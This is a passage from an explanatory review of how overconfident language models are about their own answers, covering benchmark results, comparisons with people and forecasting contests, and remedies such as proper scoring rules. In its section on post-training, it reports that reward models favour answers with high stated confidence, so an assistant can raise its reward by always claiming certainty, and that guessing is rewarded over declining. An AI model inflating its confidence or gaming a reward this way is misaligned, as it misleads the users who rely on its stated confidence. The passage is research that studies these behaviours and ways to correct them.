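Xu and colleagues conclude that the models are less sensitive to difficulty than people. That is probably true of these models, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers didn't have the original quiz questions. The students' average of 0.7 out of 10 is far below what guessing would earn on a multiple-choice test, so they must often have had no answer to give. People can easily tell when they can't name something, but a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible answer, which makes it harder for people, as well as models, to notice that they don't know.

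The researchers also told the models to answer as somebody else, and asked for the estimates separately from the answers. Models playing an expert became more confident and models playing a layperson became less confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The confidence of Llama 3 and Claude 3 also varied with the character's age, race and sex, while GPT-4o's varied much less. The paper is inconsistent on some details, describing Asian characters as more confident in one place and underconfident in another.

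The same model played the experts and laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study, so the results show that a model's stated confidence depends partly on the character it is playing. Xu and colleagues treat these results as evidence about overplacement, but they can't establish whether a model rates itself above real people.

### How far the studies agree

The two studies that tested GPT-4o alongside people both found it more overconfident than people were. It was overconfident by 26 points on Sun and colleagues' questions, and by 15 to 22 points on Cash and colleagues' trivia and university questions. People ranged from 8 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident on the same tests. GPT-4o's overconfidence depends heavily on the task, however, and was only about 5 points in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test.

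The studies don't support the same conclusion about language models in general. Before playing a trivia game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its score by more than people underestimated theirs. After playing, it underestimated its score by less than they did. Michael and colleagues describe models as overconfident "like people", but they tested no people, so the average gap of 9 points they found in models can't show whether models or people are more overconfident.

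Difficulty complicates the comparison because the same questions aren't always hard for both people and models. People and ChatGPT tended to get the same drawings wrong, and their accuracy on each word had a correlation of 0.87. On the trivia, people's accuracy was almost unrelated to any chatbot's. A quiz that is easy for people can therefore be hard for a model, and that difficulty alone can make the model look overconfident.

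Expertise might change the human results more. Cash and colleagues note that they compared average people with some of the best chatbots, and suggest testing specialists. Experts might be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, or they might be sure and wrong more often, and neither study has enough skilled people to tell. The *GRACE* matches used experienced players, but recorded buzzes instead of confidence percentages. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* tested specialists on predicting how experiments turned out. Both the experts and the models were right more often when they were more confident. The paper calls this calibration, but it is discrimination, and the models' confidence wasn't a probability, so it couldn't be too high or too low.

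In Sun and colleagues' study, newer models had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, but only because they answered more questions correctly. From GPT-3.5 to o1, accuracy rose from 35% to 81% while confidence stayed at about 95%. Cash and colleagues saw no clear improvement over a year and a half of testing, but they changed the tasks along with the models, so they could have missed a real improvement.

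Don Moore, who worked on both *The Trouble With Overconfidence* and the life-expectancy test, has since run a study that measures all three kinds of overconfidence. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's page for *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the American game show *Family Feud*, then estimated their own and others' performance. The platform collected researchers' forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026. An earlier study, which Moore (2026) describes in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, measures only overprecision, by asking for a range of possible values with a probability for each and checking whether the range is too narrow. Moore doesn't appear to have published results from either study yet.

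## Do the strongest current models still overestimate their answers?

Most of the strongest current models still overestimate their answers on hard questions, though usually by less than models did in early 2025. In a September 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models have stated confidence closer to their accuracy, and one was consistently underconfident. Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from models getting more answers right, which reduces overconfidence even if their stated confidence stays the same.

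Developers publish little evidence about how well calibrated their current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration measures in the public reports on nine recent releases, so most of what we know comes from benchmark owners and independent researchers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions released in early 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Scale Labs' results page for the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. The prompt tells each model to give a final answer and say how confident it is in that answer, as OpenAI researchers had done with SimpleQA, their 2024 collection of short factual questions. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the official one.

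The calibration error resembles expected calibration error (ECE), but researchers square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then take the square root of the average. This *root mean square* gives large gaps more weight, so it is never lower than ECE for the same groups of answers.

According to Scale Labs, the models available at the launch got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. With so few right answers, an error that large must come mainly from overconfidence. But the organisers had accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met that condition. As with the *GRACE* questions, this selection exaggerates the overconfidence of the models involved. Later models were not used to select the questions, so some of their improvement would have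 appeared even if they were no better at judging their answers.

An August 2025 version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures for the leading models of that summer, and a May 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives those for their successors. Each cell in the middle columns shows accuracy, then calibration error in points:

| Developer | August 2025 | May 2026 | Change in accuracy | Change in error |
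|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 25.3% / 50 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 44.3% / 38 | +19 | −12 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 21.6% / 72 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 46.4% / 51 | +25 | −21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 11.5% / 71 | Claude Opus 4.7: 36.2% / 47 | +25 | −24 |

If a model always states the same overly high confidence, each extra point of accuracy lowers its calibration error by one point. For all three developers, the error fell by no more than accuracy rose, so greater accuracy alone could explain the improvement.

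Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence can't be much higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error. From the older to the newer models, this rough upper limit rose from 94% to 97% for Google and from 75% to 82% for OpenAI, and stayed at 83% for Anthropic. These limits give no evidence that average confidence was lower in the newer models.

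GPT-5's limit of 75% suggests that OpenAI's models had become less confident before August 2025. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues had already reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that two OpenAI reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. By autumn 2026, the second-placed system on Scale Labs' page had 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20 points, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51 points. The leader was right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39 points.

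Mistakes in the answer key make all these errors look larger than they are. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong. Suppose a model reports 50% confidence on such questions and is right on half of them, so it is calibrated. If 30% of the official answers are wrong, only about 35% of the model's answers will be marked correct, and it will look 15 points overconfident.

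The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gets about 80% of them right, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 20 points. Published scores for the new set seem to cover only accuracy.

### A system that always says 95%

Rising accuracy can make a system look much better calibrated when its self-knowledge hasn't improved at all. Imagine one that reports 95% confidence in every answer:

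| Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 points | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 35 points | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 15 points | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 5 points | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The model's ECE equals its overconfidence, so both fall from 55 points to 5. The Brier score also improves greatly. Only AUROC stays the same, because it measures discrimination alone. A user of the version that is 90% accurate will see far fewer mistakes, but the model will still give each one 95% confidence.

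GPT-5.6 Sol behaves much like this imaginary system. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents from six laboratories on questions in a "clean" condition and in one where the evidence was buried. These are some of its results for the OpenAI model:

| Condition | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
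| Buried | 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Buried | 80–89% | 3 | 86% | 33.3% |
| Buried | 60–79% | 2 | 75% | 0% |

A calibrated system would make about two mistakes in 123 answers at 98.5% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol made 21, far too many to be due to chance. When the evidence was buried, it rated only five answers below 90%, and four of those were wrong. But it made 26 mistakes in that condition, so someone who rejected every answer rated below 90% would still have accepted 22 wrong ones.

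Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

A related OpenAI model did show some ability to rank its chances on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave each one a probability of success, and after an audit removed 13, it tried to settle the other 87. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher probability about 71% of the time.

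That is a respectable result for a set without problems the model rated as hopeless, which would have been the easiest to rank correctly. But AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities were too high. The model also gave these probabilities before attempting the problems, so they don't show whether it could recognise a flaw in a finished proof.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private multiple-choice test from July, provides the clearest exception to overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. It was also clearly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the worst score, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester, but one person's result is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

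Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence may not extend to harder questions. Its successor, Opus 4.7, had a calibration error of 47 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where it answered barely a third of the questions correctly. The two are different models, but the contrast looks like the hard-easy effect. *ConfidenceBench* also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, so good calibration in one model is only weak evidence that its successor will be well calibrated.

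### Tests that let a model decline

Some factual tests score a model's decision to answer instead of the probability it states. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model needs to be more cautious than in quizbowl to score well.

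The penalty can change which model comes first. On a version of the board from before June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on net score, at 20. By subtraction, it got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, at 33. Its accuracy was at most 56%, so it got at most about 23% of the questions wrong.

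Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. That implies wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, leaving 9% that it declined or only partly answered. The next table compares it with an imaginary cautious system that gets 60% right and 2% wrong and declines the rest:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious system |
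|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 2 | 67% | 55 | 56 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 54 |

If a wrong answer lost twice as many points as a right one gained, the cautious system would score slightly higher. But a model told about the higher penalty might decline to answer more often, so a fair test would state the penalty in advance.

Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of roughly 57%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. Only Fable 5.2 scored above 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon got at most about two-thirds of the questions right.

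A perfectly calibrated model could have a hallucination rate of 57%, so that rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence. Suppose a model has 100% confidence in 61 answers out of every 100, 60% in another 30, and none in the last nine. It should give the 30 answers, because each is more likely to gain a point than to lose one. Of those, 18 will be right and 12 wrong, which gives 79% accuracy, a net score of 67 and a hallucination rate of 57%, just like Claude Fable 5.2. To find out whether Fable 5.2 is overconfident, researchers would need to know its confidence in the answers it chose to give.

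A low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Recent gains on the test owe more to knowledge than to restraint. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models led on net score because of their low hallucination rates. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) credited Claude Fable 5's record score to its accuracy and not to fewer hallucinations. (An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the questions for it.)

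Claude Opus 5 then scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Both can rise together if a model answers more questions correctly but declines far fewer of those it can't answer. For example, a model that goes from 50 right and 18 wrong to 60 right and 20 wrong raises its net score from 32 to 40, while its hallucination rate rises from 36% to 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% shows that a developer can also produce a model that usually declines when it can't answer, at least if the developer accepts fewer right answers.

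### Does longer reasoning help?

Leading models now usually reason at length before they answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but results from other studies are mixed.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several valid solutions, asking them to find as many as they could. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while models that reasoned at length became less confident. Unlike on a question with one right answer, a longer search on these tasks may turn up extra solutions, which is a sign that the first list was incomplete.

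In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), small models answered questions designed to trap them into faulty reasoning. Letting them reason more could raise their confidence more than their accuracy. The paper presents this as a pattern in small models on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers obtain confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that interpret images. With reasoning, calibration usually got worse when confidence came from token probabilities. For one model on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 5 points to 20. But when confidence came from agreement among repeated samples, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and question set. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, showed both effects on MathVista:

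| Source of confidence | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 40 points | 51 points |
| Agreement among samples | 52 points | 27 points |

This makes sense, because the token probabilities of a final answer miss doubts about the reasoning behind it, which separate samples can reveal.

*ConfidenceBench* is the most relevant of these studies to the confidence that leading models state in words or numbers, and it links longer reasoning to better calibration. Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model well calibrated, though, since reasoning models still have large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam.

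### Forecasting contests

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The best AI systems are now about as good at this as skilled people.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. These are the bot team's average scores against the professionals, where zero means a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

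| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer questions ran from May to August. If the teams of professionals and top bots were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, so this result is a statistical tie. This applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals each did better than every bot.

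AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the standings on 20 August with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places.

A third comparison, from July 2026, had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since.

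These results don't show that the systems can detect their own wrong answers, because the probability of an event differs from the probability that an answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, though, we can convert one into the other. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance is in effect answering "no rain" with 70% confidence.

Converting forecasts into answers can reveal overconfidence that doesn't show up in the average forecast. Suppose a bot gives a 95% chance to each of 100 events, of which 80 happen, and a 5% chance to each of another 100, of which 20 happen. Its average forecast is 50%, and half the events happen, so its forecasts seem neither too high nor too low overall. But a 5% forecast counts as answering "no" with 95% confidence, so the bot was 95% confident in all 200 answers and got only 80% right, which makes it 15 points overconfident.

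The tasks also differ in the source of uncertainty. A 50% forecast may be the best anyone could make for an event that hasn't happened yet, whereas 50% confidence in a quiz reflects a gap in the player's knowledge, because the answer already exists. A quiz player must also produce an answer and then judge it, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. A forecasting bot can give a probability without first choosing an answer.

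Forecasting scores improve with knowledge as well as calibration, so a bot can compensate for some overconfidence by finding better information. Its calibration may also depend heavily on its developer. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the results with a calibration step, and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. If events that a model rates at 95% happen only 80% of the time, its developer can lower those forecasts to 80% before the contest scores them.

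## Why do models overestimate their own answers, and what reduces it?

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models more accurate but much worse calibrated. It can't be the whole cause, because some models are overconfident even before post-training. The most promising remedy is to train a model with a score that rewards it for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. This lowers its average confidence and helps it tell right answers from wrong ones, though large errors remain on unfamiliar subjects. Most of the evidence comes from small open models.

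### What post-training changes

A *base model* is trained only to predict text, and its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, which means the model scores best when it gives each word its true probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models should therefore be well calibrated. Post-training rewards other things, such as answers that people like, which weakens the pressure towards accurate probabilities.

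Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions both with plain text and in the chat format that users normally see. These are the average expected calibration errors (ECE), in points:

| Version | Probability of the chosen answer | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
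| Base model | 6 | 10 | 39 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 19 | 27 | 55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 22 | 29 | 61 |

In the first column, post-training added 13.1 points of error and the chat format another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points and then by 1.1, so harder questions or weaker knowledge can't explain the change. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case. After post-training it was right 58% of the time in chat format, with an ECE of 42 points, so it must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. (The paper describes the errors in this column as covering all four options, but they are too large for that and fit only the chosen answer.)

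Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause of miscalibration. That seems right for the first two columns but not for the third, where base models already had an error of 39 points. Most of the options they rated were wrong, so a tendency to give high numbers would explain that error.

Models may pick up that habit from their training text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated confidences in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and noted a similar pattern in training text. People probably write "I'm 90% sure" far more often than "I'm 35% sure". The similarity suggests that models are imitating what people write, but doesn't prove it.

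### Rewards for sounding sure

Post-training combines many steps, so comparing finished models can't show which step makes them overestimate their answers. One likely cause is training on people's preferences. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a *reward model* learns to score that answer higher. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard test of reward models. One copy of an answer got a score from 7 to 10, and an otherwise identical copy got 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the answer had lost the original comparison. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by writing "Confidence: 10" after every answer. They also compared two assistants before and after preference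 training. The assistants' stated confidences were spread along the scale before the training, and most were near the top afterwards.

The likely reason is that the comparisons used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores, so the reward models never learn when high confidence is deserved. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that people had chosen and to low confidence on answers they had rejected. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher when trained with the corrected reward model than with the ordinary one. The higher accuracy may explain some of the drop in ECE, but discrimination also improved across their tests. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the before-and-after comparison.

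Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

adjusted reward = *a* + 2(*a* − *b*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *a* is the answer's score without its confidence statement, *b* is a running average of past scores, and *s* is the stated confidence. The reward is highest at 100% confidence if the answer scores above average, and at 0% if it scores below. This trains the model to be more confident in better answers, but as with absolute error, stating 70% never earns the highest reward, even when 70% is the model's honest estimate. The rule also depends on the reward model's scores, which may not reflect whether an answer is true.

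### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it can expect eight more right answers and 32 wrong ones:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines the 40 |
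|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 60 |

In general, with a penalty of *k* points, guessing pays when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2), and 9 for 90%. They leave open whether current models would follow such an instruction accurately. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

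This explains well why models answer when they could decline. DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It explains overstated confidence less well, because grading by accuracy rewards neither honest nor exaggerated confidence. A model could guess, say it is 20% sure, and lose nothing on a test that scores only the answer.

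Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba base model, by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers only. On six kinds of question it had not trained on, its accuracy stayed at about 54% while ECE rose from 40 to 46 points. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance. An error of 46 points at 54% accuracy means the model reported almost complete certainty every time. Training removed what little variation there had been in its stated confidence, but most of the overconfidence was there before training.

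### Confidence in one's own answer, or in any answer

Where an answer appears in a conversation also affects confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answers either in the model's own turn or in a user's message, then asked how likely they were to be right. This is how much higher confidence was, in points, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Measure | Average of six open models | Range | GPT-5.2 |
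|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 | 7 to 31 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 1.5 to 35 | 11 |
| Phrase | 27 | 2.5 to 46 | 22 |

The researchers call this *ownership bias*. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had picked the answer over the alternatives, but the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The effect appeared on questions without options too, where average differences ranged from about 8 to 20 points.

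Most models are too ready to accept an answer whoever gives it, and presenting the answer as their own makes the overconfidence worse. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as a user's. Since the totals were above 100% even for the user's answers, a bias against those answers can't explain the difference.

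Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this readiness *suggestibility*. A model that knows little about someone might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The researchers had Qwen3-8B produce ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rate each one in isolation. Its total confidence across the ten tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly. A listener needs the opposite, because a model that doesn't know the answer should have low confidence in all ten.

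### Do models carry better information than they state?

If a model's internal activity contained a good estimate of its accuracy, researchers could extract that estimate instead of teaching the model to judge itself. Two studies from 2026 looked for one and reached partly different conclusions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a trivia question, its own answer and then a request for its confidence. A language model processes text in order, so the request can't affect its internal activity at the line break right after the answer. When the researchers replaced that activity on a high-confidence question with the activity from a low-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The model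 therefore seems to form an estimate automatically as it finishes an answer, then retrieve it when asked.

The activity at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for only 10%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how likely the words were. But it was no better at identifying right answers than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

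Miao and Ungar had three small open models answer each question 50 times, and looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that predicted its share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern's strength correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across groups of similar questions. A different pattern predicted stated confidence, and the two were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but fails to report it.

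The right angle is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because two patterns in a model can be at right angles and still rise and fall together from question to question. The height and weight axes on a chart are at right angles, yet tall people tend to weigh more. The accuracy pattern also comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, so it measures how hard the question is for the model and can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Kumaran and colleagues measured activity after the answer, in a larger, post-trained model. These differences may explain much of the disagreement.

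Internal activity isn't always easy to use, either. Damani and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the final layer of their model, and it had an AUROC of just 0.55 on the kind of question it was trained on. A full language model trained for the same job reached 0.66.

### Rescaling confidence

The easiest remedy replaces each stated confidence with the share of past answers at that level that were correct, without changing the model. *Isotonic regression*, a common way to do this, models accuracy with a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

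Such a curve can correct the average but barely improves discrimination. It also relies on new questions being similar to those used to fit it. If a model always reports 95% and is right 70% of the time on the developer's questions, rescaling changes every report to 70%. That matches its accuracy on those questions, but it is 25 points too high on a subject where the model is right 45% of the time and 20 points too low on one where it is right 90% of the time.

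A separate predictor is more flexible than a curve because it reads each question and answer, but it also learns from past results, so its calibration can be much worse on new kinds of questions. One of Damani and colleagues' predictors had an ECE of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on new kinds. For another, trained on mathematics, ECE rose from 10 points to 33.

Miao and Ungar used the internal pattern to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, corrected that estimate with isotonic regression fitted on separate questions, and adjusted the model's activity until its stated confidence matched the corrected estimate. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 15 points to 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35 to 3 for Mistral 7B and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. They don't report AUROC. Adjustments learned from mathematics also moved confidence up and down on other subjects, but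 the calibration results cover only mathematics. A developer with this much access to the model could skip the adjustment and display the corrected estimate.

### Presenting the answer as a user's

To counter ownership bias, a user can start a new exchange after the model answers, paste in the question and answer as their own text, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 10 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 26 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 8, 9 and 11 points, respectively.

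Some of this would happen with any change that made models less confident, because three-quarters of the MMLU options they rated were wrong. The gains were usually smaller on other tests:

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Common misconceptions | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| MMLU without options | 6 | 15 | 18 |

The remedy therefore carries over to new subjects, as expected of a method that needs no training. Whether it helps models tell right answers from wrong ones is unclear, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC. They found a group of wrong answers that received up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own but almost none when presented as a user's, which is a hopeful sign. Across all answers, though, they found no clear difference in how the change affected right and wrong ones.

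### Making the model consider alternatives

People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tried something similar with nine models. Each answered questions first without help and then with four options, one right and three plausible but wrong. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
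| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35% → 73% | 45 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% → 47% | 75 → 32 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easier) | 90% → 96% | 7 → 8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90% → 95% | 3 → 5 |

Seeing the right answer among four options makes a question much easier, which could explain much of the large improvement on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 41, so its confidence may have barely changed. Chhikara attributes the slightly larger errors on TriviaQA to inflated confidence. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's error of 8.3 points, because a model that is right 95.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.4 points on average. GPT-4o must have been underconfident on some answers. The study doesn't measure discrimination, and its multiple-choice format differs from quizbowl, where players aren't given options.

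Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method is better suited to a quiz, because the model produces the alternatives itself. The model rates each answer separately, and the researchers divide its confidence in the main answer by the total of all its ratings. Suppose a model gives 90% to Willy Wonka, 60% to Christ and 30% to the Mad Hatter. Its corrected confidence in Willy Wonka is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50%. If the total is below 100%, the original confidence stands. A second, much smaller model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples that give the main answer.

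| Model and test | Method | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | P(True) | 24 | 0.82 |
| | Agreement among samples | 24 | 0.79 |
| | DINCO | 10 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | P(True) | 55 | 0.64 |
| | Agreement among samples | 22 | 0.75 |
| | DINCO | 9 | 0.79 |
| | DINCO without token probabilities | 16 | 0.61 |

With token probabilities, DINCO improved calibration and discrimination on both hard and easier questions. It also gave good results on biographies and biomedical questions. Simple agreement between samples still performed worse than DINCO, even with 100 samples instead of ten.

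The last row is the relevant one for most closed models. Without token probabilities, GPT-4.1's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than simple agreement did. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.75 for agreement. A user who wants realistic percentages might accept this tradeoff, but a quizbowl system would probably do better with agreement alone.

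### Training with a proper scoring rule

The remedies so far compensate for training that never rewarded the model for reporting accurate probabilities. Researchers can add that reward by including a proper scoring rule in the training.

ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues developed, applies the Brier score to the numbers a model might write. When the model is about to state its confidence, it gives some probability *q*ᵢ to each number *i* from 0 to 100. The training penalty is

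sum over *i* of *q*ᵢ × (outcome − *i*/100)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model does best by writing its true chance of being right. No one has to tell it the correct confidence for any question, only whether each answer was right. Li and colleagues used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The last two columns average the results on four other sets, including trivia and mathematics:

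| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on new sets | AUROC on new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Discrimination improved on new subjects for all three models, so the training did more than lower their stated confidence. But Ministral's AUROC stayed at about 0.51 on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an ECE of 10 points and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 16 points and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

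Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is

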